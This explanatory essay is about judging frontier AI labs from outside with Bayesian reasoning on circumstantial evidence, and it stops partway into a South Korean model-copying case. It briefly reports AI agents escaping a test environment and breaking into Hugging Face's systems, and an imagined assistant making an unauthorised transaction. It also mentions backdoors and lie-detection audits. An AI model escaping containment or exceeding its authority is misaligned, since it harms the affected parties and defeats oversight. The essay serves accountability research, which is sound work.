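# Judging AI Labs from Outside: How to Combine Weak and Circumstantial Evidence

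## What outsiders can see of an AI lab, and the arithmetic of evidence

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and keep most of what they know about those models private. Outsiders still have to judge these companies, as when an auditor checks a safety claim, a journalist follows up a tip, or a regulator or watchdog group investigates an accident. Sometimes the inquiry leads to an accusation, such as that a lab trained a model on data it had promised not to use, quietly gave paying customers a weaker model than before, or left a bad test result out of a report. The investigators can rarely inspect the model or the company's files, so they have to rely on clues, most of which have an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one.

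Judging a lab from outside therefore mostly means weighing evidence. This requires some knowledge of what outsiders can and cannot see, and of Bayes' rule, a short formula from probability theory for calculating how much a clue should change a belief.

### What labs keep private and what outsiders can reach

Four kinds of material would settle most accusations quickly. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model, study its inner workings and compare it with others. The training data is the text, code and images from which the model learned. Logs record what the model did and what staff ran on the company's machines. Internal messages can show what people knew and when. Some developers, such as those behind Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish weights, but outsiders cannot see the logs or messages, and usually cannot see the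 training data.

Outsiders have to make do with other things:

- Model outputs. Anyone with an account can question a released model. Companies can update a model silently, however, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that an investigator may then be unable to reproduce an earlier result. They advise keeping transcripts, timestamps and version numbers.
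- Published documents, such as safety reports, policies and court filings. The company under suspicion wrote many of them.
- Accounts from insiders, who saw part of what happened and may be in dispute with their employer.
- Physical traces, such as buildings, power connections and cooling equipment. These bear on how much computing a company could do, and less on what it did.

### Levels of access

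Auditors classify investigations by how much access the investigator has to the system. Much of their vocabulary comes from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted and extended it for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more |
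| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the system through an interface, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | Examine weights and activations freely, and train the model further |
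| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor may have many documents but no way to query the model, or the reverse. The term "grey-box" can be ambiguous, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it differently, to mean having logs, prompts and records of a model's actions without any view of its internals.

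Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list the access each type of auditor usually has. A company's own teams have white-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. This seems to overstate the access third-party auditors get, because Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that labs often give only black-box access even to evaluators they invite.

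Casper and colleagues identified several limits of black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so good answers do not rule out failures that ordinary tests miss, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on). The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so when a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The results depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask, and a developer who knows those questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Finally, explanations of a model's answers are often unreliable when they are based only on its outputs. An outsider with a transcript can therefore show that a model did something, but would struggle to show why, or to show that a model never does something.

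Black-box access has expanded since 2024, at least for invited evaluators. Charnock and colleagues define it to include earlier versions of the model, versions without safety training, the model's raw written reasoning, and the ability to turn off filters. They propose three levels that combine access to the model with information and time. Level 1 pairs this expanded black-box access with basic information and at least 20 business days, which they interpret as the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Level 2 adds grey-box access and fuller information. Level 3 provides white-box access, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model as of January 2026. Evaluators have often had less than Level 1 access. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A journalist with a paid subscription has even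 less access, testing the commercial product with its safeguards and usage limits in place.

### When more access helps

How much all this matters depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, its view into the model under audit and the number of queries it could use, then measured how well it did.

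Their first task was to audit fairness by estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large. This gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an outsider who can collect enough of them is in a good position to measure it.

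The results were different when the simulated developer was dishonest and sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, choosing the substitute to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor scored about 0.50 however many queries it made. Seeing the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average, and also seeing the layer of the network nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06.

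The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and for some kinds a deeper view of the model made them perform worse.

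The first two tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs, and a better auditing method might learn more from the same access, so the figures will not carry over to a frontier lab, though the contrast between tasks probably will. An auditor can answer a statistical question about a model's behaviour by making many queries, but queries are a poor substitute for access when the question is whether the company is showing its real model at all.

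### What invited evaluators see

Labs have begun to let selected evaluators inside, on terms that matter to anyone reading the evaluators' reports. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

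A broader scheme followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, lists four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, and may explain those limits publicly. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved employees and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the arrangement. It will still redact confidential information before the assessors publish.

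Who controls publication of evaluators' findings remains in dispute. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control. Weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. An evaluator's report is better evidence than a press release, but a reader should give it less weight if the lab chose the questions or edited the answers.

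### Circumstantial evidence and Bayes' rule

Nearly everything an outsider can gather is circumstantial evidence, which bears on a claim only through an inference, so more than one explanation fits it. Suppose a lab is accused of deliberately training its model on the answers to a public test. An engineer's report of watching a colleague do it would be direct evidence. If the model does far better on the published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the evidence is circumstantial, because the lab may have cheated, or copies of the answers may have spread across the web and ended up in the training data without anyone noticing.

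Circumstantial evidence, such as fingerprints, can be stronger than direct evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, because eyewitnesses make mistakes and sometimes lie. The strength of a clue depends on how much more probable the clue is under one explanation than under the other, and that comparison can be made exact.

Write A for the accusation, E for the clue, and P(A | E) for the probability of A given E. The definition of conditional probability gives one equation for the accusation being true and one for its being false:

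P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(not A | E) = P(E | not A) × P(not A) / P(E)

Divide the first equation by the second and P(E) cancels. This is convenient, since an outsider rarely knows how common a clue is overall. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = ( P(A) / P(not A) ) × ( P(E | A) / P(E | not A) )

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that the accusation is true before anyone counts the clue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b).

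The numbers in this example are invented. The prior probability that the lab cheats is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. In a real case, that figure should start from a base rate, the frequency of such conduct among comparable labs. The suspicious gap in scores appears at 60% of labs that cheat and 10% of labs that do not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

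Working with counts gives the same answer. Of 100 such labs, 10 cheat and 90 do not. The gap appears at 6 of the labs that cheat and 9 of those that do not, so 6 of the 15 labs with a gap, or 40%, have cheated. An accusation based on the gap is therefore still more likely to be false than true. Mistaking the likelihood ratio of 6 for odds of 6 to 1 would put the probability of cheating at 86%.

With several clues it is easier to work in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

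log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

In base-10 logarithms the example becomes −0.954 + 0.778 = −0.176, which is again odds of 6 to 9. A second clue with a ratio of 3 adds 0.477 and brings the total to 0.301, or odds of 2 to 1. A third clue, half as probable if the lab cheated as if it did not, has a ratio of 1/2. This clue favors the lab, so it subtracts 0.301 from the same sum and brings the total to 0, or even odds.

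Simple addition is valid only if the clues are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the accusation is true, seeing one clue does not change the probability of another. Two news stories that rest on the same anonymous source fail this condition.

A clue with a ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0 and adds nothing. In the dishonest-developer simulation, the auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions had roughly this kind of clue, because a dishonest developer was about as likely as an honest one to give any single answer.

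### Event, cause and intent

Accusations against labs often fail to separate whether something happened, what caused it, and whether anyone intended or concealed it. In the test example, the event is that the training data contained the answers. The cause may be a careless web crawl or a person who put them there. Intent depends on what that person wanted, and concealment on what the company did once it knew.

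Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an imagined case to separate what a system did from why it did so and who is responsible. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause may be tampering with the training data or with the documents the assistant consults, instructions an outsider planted in its input, a model update that changed its behaviour, or inadequate checks on its transactions. The firm has the logs and can replay parts of the episode, and the company that made the model can look for tampered training data. A regulator who has only the outputs may agree with them about what happened, but must experiment on a substitute model to explain it and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

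A clue can have a high likelihood ratio for one of these questions and a ratio of 1 for another. The score gap is good evidence that the answers were in the training data, but it can't distinguish cheating from accident, since leaked answers raise the score either way. Suppose the 40% in the example is roughly the product of a 90% chance that the answers were in the data and a 44% chance that, if they were, someone put them there on purpose. The score gap supports the 90%, but the 44% comes entirely from assumptions made before anyone looked at the scores.

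Each added claim also lowers the probability that the whole account is true. If deliberate cheating is 40% probable, and a lab that cheated had a 50% chance of hiding it, the probability of both is 20%, even though the event itself is 90% probable. Concealment also needs separate evidence, because a lab that contaminated its data by accident may still hide the mistake. Much of that evidence would be in internal messages, which, according to the critics, OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot read either.

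## Starting odds: base rates and the effect of searching widely

People who find a striking clue often leave out the prior odds, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the earlier example of the suspicious test scores, it would have turned 40% into 86%. Suppose that 5% of comparable model releases involve a particular breach, such as training on the answers to a public test. A clue appears in 80% of releases with the breach and 4% of releases without it, so its likelihood ratio is 20. Of every 1,000 releases, 50 involve the breach, and 40 of those show the clue. Of the 950 releases without the breach, 38 also show the clue. The probability that a release with the clue involves the breach is therefore 40 out of 78, or 51%. Someone who neglected the base rate would put it at 95%.

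The prosecutor's fallacy leads to much the same error. People commit it when they confuse the probability of the clue if the lab is innocent with the probability that the lab is innocent given the clue. Only 4% of honest releases look like this one, but it is easy to misread that as a 4% chance that this release is honest, when the correct figure is 49%.

The table applies the same clue to 1,000 releases at three base rates.

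| Base rate | Guilty releases with the clue | Innocent releases with the clue | Probability of a breach, given the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 30% | 240 | 28 | 90% |

With the same evidence, the accused lab is probably innocent in the first row and probably guilty in the last. To be 95% sure of guilt, an investigator would need a likelihood ratio of about 44 if the base rate were 30%, 361 if it were 5%, and 1,881 if it were 1%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on where the base rate comes from.

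### How often AI companies keep their promises

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often frontier labs hide bad test results or secretly swap one model for another. The closest research is on whether AI companies keep their public promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made, nearly all of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

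A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so we can't conclude that the companies broke the other 47% of their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, where some secrecy may be good security. Other scores may be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

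A promise to publish something is easier to check, because the promise is broken if the document is missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. The number of signatories later grew to 20. According to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 (40%) still had no published framework.

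Companies that do publish frameworks often rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with the company's own account of what had changed, and these eight contained 392 material changes. Companies left 64% of those changes unidentified on a strict reading, which requires the account to identify the commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. They left 30% unidentified on a lenient reading, which gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, companies left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

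It is therefore quite common for a lab to loosen a promise without saying so. Catching a lab doing this matters to anyone relying on the promise, but it is weak evidence that the lab is more deceptive than its rivals. Zhu has no comparison with other industries and warns against treating silence as proof of concealment. The same documents also produced rates of 30% and 64% under different definitions, so a base rate can double when the definition changes.

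Rewriting a promise is different from breaking it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The rate is probably higher than four in nine among companies that had a framework to weaken, since at least three of the other five had never published one. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits.

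These studies support a prior of roughly 40% that a company failed to deliver a document it had promised, and they suggest that quietly loosening policies is routine. They are a poor guide to accusations of deliberate deception, because missing a deadline or softening a policy takes much less nerve than falsifying a result.

### Corporate fraud, and why detected cases undercount

Research on corporate fraud is closer to that kind of conduct. It also addresses a problem that affects any list of known scandals, which is that successful deception never gets onto the list. The share of firms caught depends both on how many commit fraud and on sensitivity, the probability that auditors, reporters or regulators detect misconduct when it is present. If there are no false accusations among the detected cases, then

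true rate = detected rate / sensitivity

Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows how many frauds went uncaught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Meanwhile, journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were searching the same companies for similar frauds.

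Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other firms, which several comparisons from 1998 to 2000 supported, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, sensitivity in normal times is the detection rate among the other firms divided by the detection rate among Andersen's former clients. For the two kinds of misconduct that new auditors were best placed to find, the estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three went undetected.

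As a check, they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when attention had moved on. The two groups no longer differed significantly, so it is less likely that Andersen had simply attracted worse clients.

Dividing the detected rates by 0.33 gives these estimates for an average year between 1998 and 2005:

| Type of misconduct | Firms later caught | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 0.8% | 2.5% |
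| Misconduct that led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission | 2.6% | 8% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 10% |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 13.5% | 41% |

The main estimate is 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. It may well be too low, because the scrutiny after Enron can't have exposed every fraud. But it also counts allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

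Nobody seems to have done anything similar for AI labs, but the same correction applies. Suppose outsiders have confirmed some kind of breach in 5% of releases and catch only a third of the cases. The true rate is then 15%, and a clue with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability to 78% instead of 51%. If some of the confirmed cases were false accusations, 15% would be too high, because dividing by a third triples those errors too.

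Sensitivity can also differ between companies. Dyck and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of shareholder lawsuits at 0.47 for large firms and 0.29 for small ones. The difference is probably because lawyers gain less from suing a small company. An AI company with a clean record may likewise have attracted fewer reporters, so its record is a poor basis for a low prior.

A base rate should also use the same unit as the accusation. The 10% is the share of firms committing fraud in a given year, but judging an accusation about one model release requires a rate per release. If a lab makes ten releases a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of involving a breach, the chance of at least one breach in the year is about 40%.

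### Searching until something turns up

So far the investigator has had one clue about one release. But software makes it easy to run hundreds of checks on dozens of models, which creates the multiple comparisons problem. If every lab is innocent, 1,000 checks with a 1% false-alarm rate should still produce ten alarms. Suppose instead that five of the 1,000 checks concern real breaches, and that each breach has an 80% chance of setting off its alarm. The investigator can then expect four true alarms and about ten false ones, so any particular alarm has only a 29% chance of being true.

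The problem can be worse when all the checks concern one lab and the investigator would have counted any suspicious result as evidence. With 100 independent checks at the same 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent lab has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Even if a guilty lab were certain to set one off, the likelihood ratio for "we found something" would be only 1/0.63, or about 1.6. A reader who hears about the one alarm but not the other 99 checks could easily think the ratio was as high as 100.

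Searching does less harm when one of the candidates must be guilty. Imagine that someone has scraped a private forum to collect training data, and that 201 companies could have done it. The forum's records show that the scraping program had unusual settings, which 2% of companies use. A reporter picks a company at random and finds that it uses them. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, analyse this situation, known as the island problem, for a population of N + 1 people, one of whom is a criminal with a trait that each person has with probability p. The prior odds against a randomly chosen person are 1 to N. The likelihood ratio is 1/p, because the criminal certainly has the trait. The posterior odds are therefore 1 to Np, and

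probability of guilt = 1 / (1 + Np)

For the scraping case this is 1 / (1 + 200 × 0.02), or 20%, because about four innocent companies would have the same settings. Writing that there was "only a one in 50 chance" that the company was innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The same fallacy appeared, with much more extreme numbers, in People v. Collins (1968), which the section on combining clues covers.

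If the reporter instead checks companies in random order until one matches, the probability of guilt rises to 24%. It is higher because a match on a single random pick is slight evidence that the settings are common, while a match found by searching until one turns up is not. Slooten and Meester also allow for a biased choice of suspect by multiplying the odds by the probability of picking this company if it is guilty, divided by the probability of picking it if another company is guilty. This factor is above 1 if a well-informed tip led to the choice, and below 1 if the real culprit has been pointing reporters towards this company.

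Most suspicions about labs come with no guarantee that anyone is guilty, so investigators who search widely need to guard against false alarms. The simplest way is to record every check, including those that found nothing, so that readers can work out how many false alarms to expect by chance. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with a justification for each. Zhu froze the written rules for classifying changes early in the work and released them along with the coding sheets.

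Zhu's records also show how hard it is to keep to a plan. The first pass through the documents raised six questions that the rules had not settled, so Zhu froze the rules only after that pass. Later re-examination changed 125 decisions about whether a company had announced a change, 84 of them in the company's favour, from silent to partially announced. Zhu both wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and the second opinions came from language models. The records disclose all this, so readers can at least judge how much it matters.

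An investigator can also set a stricter threshold for each check. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of checks, so keeping that risk to 5% over 1,000 checks requires a false-alarm rate of 0.005% for each one. But with a threshold that strict, the investigator will miss many real breaches.

Testing the suspicion on fresh data is usually better. In the example with four true alarms and ten false ones, a second round of equally good checks should leave, on average, about three true alarms and 0.1 false ones. That raises the probability that a surviving alarm is true from 29% to 97%. The second test can't include the data that first suggested the accusation. If a model does strangely well on one public exam, the investigator should write down what result they would expect on a different exam if the model had cheated, and then run that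 exam.

The 97% figure holds only if false alarms happen independently. A false alarm with a lasting cause will recur every time the test is repeated. For example, unrelated models may share the feature that looked like proof of copying, which was a difficulty in the Solar Open case described in the next section. A second test should therefore use a different method as well as different data.

### The Apple Card complaints

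Sometimes the public does the searching and nobody keeps a record of it. In August 2019 Apple launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs, which used an algorithm to set each customer's credit limit. On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known software developer, complained on Twitter that the card was "sexist" because it had given him 20 times his wife's limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Wieczner and Morris (2019) reported in Fortune that her limit was $57.24. In *About the Apple Card*, his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote that the company's representatives had told her, "It's just the algorithm."

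MIT Technology Review reported that she had the better credit score, and that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had replied to the thread with a similar story. Wozniak's limit was ten times his wife's, even though they had no separate bank accounts or assets. Other customers joined in, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) suggested that data scientists would call the thread "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit." The blog post *Apple Card's Outsourced Algorithm* (2019) objected that Heinemeier Hansson was extrapolating from two data points that were not independent, though it agreed that the algorithm's overall fairness was worth checking.

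The objection was a good one. Millions of Americans applied for the card in its first few months. Suppose, using invented figures, that the applicants included 50,000 married couples, and that ordinary differences in credit history gave one spouse at least ten times the other's limit in one couple out of 500. A fair algorithm would then produce 100 such couples, and the wife would have the lower limit in about 50 of them. A biased algorithm might produce several hundred. We would expect two angry husbands with large followings in either case, so their complaints have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

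The complaints were also a skewed sample. Wozniak came forward after reading about a case like his own, while a man whose wife had the higher limit had little reason to join a thread about sexism. It would have been useful to know how many couples had a gap in each direction, or better, the limits of men and women with similar finances, but people on Twitter could see neither.

The regulator could see the bank's records. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applications from between the card's launch and the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Investigators also read several thousand pages of documents and interviewed people who had complained. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or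 the unintended effect of a neutral policy.

When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had just one.

Within days of the original complaints, Goldman had raised both wives' credit limits to match their husbands'. A bank facing a publicity disaster would probably do this whether or not it had discriminated, so this apparent admission also has a likelihood ratio near 1.

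The complainants were right that something had gone wrong. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing against their limit. Its finding on discrimination is also narrow, because the analysis compared people with similar credit characteristics, and the report acknowledges that a history of discrimination helped shape those characteristics. The report doesn't give the average limits for men and women or the detailed results, so outsiders can't check them. Even so, an analysis of 400,000 applications is much better evidence of how the algorithm treated women than a Twitter thread. The wives did receive much lower limits, but discrimination by the algorithm, the explanation that went viral, does not seem to have been the cause.

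### Whether any reference class fits frontier labs

A serious objection to starting from base rates at all is that no group of comparison companies clearly fits frontier labs. These labs are few, young and unusual, and some say they exist to make AI safe. Dyck and colleagues studied large US corporations from around 2000, before a major reform of accounting law. An investigator could class the same lab as a software company, a start-up or a signatory of the Seoul commitments, each with a different base rate, and choose the one that suits the accusation.

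Priors can also introduce prejudice. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Someone who grouped companies by nationality might presume from these three cases that any Chinese lab breaks its promises, though five of the other 17 signatories had not published a framework either. Such a prejudice can reinforce itself, because investigators who expect misconduct from one group will look harder at it and find more, which will seem to justify the expectation.

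The objection is a good reason to distrust any single number, but leaving out the prior does not solve the problem. An investigator who turns a likelihood ratio of 20 into a 95% probability of guilt has in effect assumed that half of all comparable labs are guilty, which is a harsher assumption than most people would defend openly.

A better response is to publish a range. For an accusation of covert deception, the fraud research might justify a range from 1% to 30%, which is wide enough to include labs much more honest and much less honest than the average large company. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 20 then gives a probability between 17% and 90%, and the investigator should admit that the answer depends on the prior. If the evidence had a combined ratio of 1,000, the same range would give 91% to nearly 100%, so critics who disagreed about the base rate could still agree that the accusation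 was probably true.

Another option is to report the break-even point, the prior above which the accusation is more likely true than not. For a likelihood ratio L, this is 1 / (1 + L). With a ratio of 20 it is just under 5%, so a journalist could write that the evidence makes a breach probable only if more than one in 21 comparable releases involves a breach. Readers can then use their own estimate of how common breaches are.

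Forensic science divides the work in a similar way. Slooten and Meester explain that the laboratory normally reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court, but that the two cannot always be kept apart. If a trait is common in one part of the population and rare in another, the likelihood ratio may depend on prior beliefs about which part the culprit belongs to. An outside investigator would have the same problem with a clue that is common among small labs and rare among large ones, and would need to publish those assumptions too. The investigator should also fix the range of prior odds before anyone sees the clue, because it is easy to find reasons for a high prior once a lab looks guilty.

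## How much a single clue is worth

Most of the likelihood ratios so far have been invented. To estimate a real one, an investigator takes cases already known to be guilty or innocent and counts how often the clue appears in each group. The share of guilty cases with the clue is called the sensitivity, and the share of innocent cases with the clue is called the false-match rate. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-match rate.

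Accusers often point out that a suspect model shares a feature with known copies, without checking how many models that weren't copied have it too. This mistake is common when someone accuses a company of taking another developer's published weights, training them a little further (fine-tuning) and presenting the result as its own work. It is avoidable, because many developers disclose which model they started from, so there are plenty of known cases to count.

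### Counting known cases

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that compares small samples of two models' weights and gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.9 or higher counts as a match. They tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented their parents, and on 107 pairs of models from unrelated families. All 13 matched their true parents, with a lowest score of 0.94. None of the unrelated pairs matched, and their highest score was 0.66.

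Dividing 13 out of 13 by 0 out of 107 gives an infinite likelihood ratio, which samples this small can't justify. If the true false-match rate were 1%, there would still be a 34% chance of seeing no false matches in 107 tries. When something has not happened in n independent tries, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which here is 2.8%. The matching lower limit on sensitivity, after 13 successes in 13 tries, is 79%. Dividing 79% by 2.8% gives a cautious likelihood ratio of about 28.

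For a middle estimate, we can add two imaginary cases to each group, one with the clue and one without:

sensitivity ≈ (13 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 93%

false-match rate ≈ (0 + 1) / (107 + 2) = 0.9%

likelihood ratio ≈ 93% / 0.9% ≈ 100

Even the pessimistic figure may be too generous, because the 107 pairs reuse the same few models and so aren't independent. The known cases should also resemble the suspected one, but the 13 derived models all came from developers who had nothing to hide. A company that wanted to pass off a copy might scramble the weights first. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that enough retraining could defeat the tool. It also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, because the two models' weights then have nothing in common.

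Other fingerprinting methods have similar records. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports near-zero false positives across about 700 suspect models, using only the models' responses to specially designed prompts. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns connected with how a model refuses requests, and it assigned all 76 derived models in its test to the right one of six families. That result is weak evidence about false matches, because the method always picked the highest-scoring family and would have done so for an unrelated model too. In a more relevant test, eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero, but eight models make only 28 pairs, so by the same rule the false-match rate could still be as high as 11%.

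The worth of a numerical clue depends on how often guilty and innocent cases score about that high. In 2025 an anonymous group used the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu model on one of Alibaba's, citing a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs of models.

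### Four kinds of test

Usually nobody has counted known cases, so the investigator must estimate both probabilities by judgement. Political scientists have terms for these judgements. They use them in process tracing, a method for working out what caused a single event, such as a war, from documents and testimony. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts clues into four tests according to whether the hypothesis makes the clue nearly certain and whether the clue would be surprising if the hypothesis were false.

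Translated into probabilities, with invented figures, the tests look like this:

| Test | Probability of the clue if guilty | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio if the clue appears | Likelihood ratio if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.80 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 0.5% | 196 | 0.02 |

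The last column comes from applying the definition of a likelihood ratio to the clue's absence:

likelihood ratio if missing = (1 − P(E | A)) / (1 − P(E | not A))

A straw in the wind barely changes the odds either way. Failing a hoop test nearly rules an accusation out, but passing means little because so many accusations against innocent labs pass too. A smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most guilty labs don't leave one, so failing to find one is only weak evidence of innocence. A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence whether the accusation passes or fails, but outsiders rarely have one.

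The boundaries between the four types of test are arbitrary, since each probability can take any value from 0 to 1. But the names help catch the common mistake of calling it a smoking gun when a model passes a hoop test.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

An accusation made in South Korea in January 2026 rested on this mistake. The government was funding five teams to build AI models from scratch and planned to eliminate one that month. The start-up Upstage had unveiled its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry judged originality by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete training record, and that a model that reused anyone's trained weights would not qualify.

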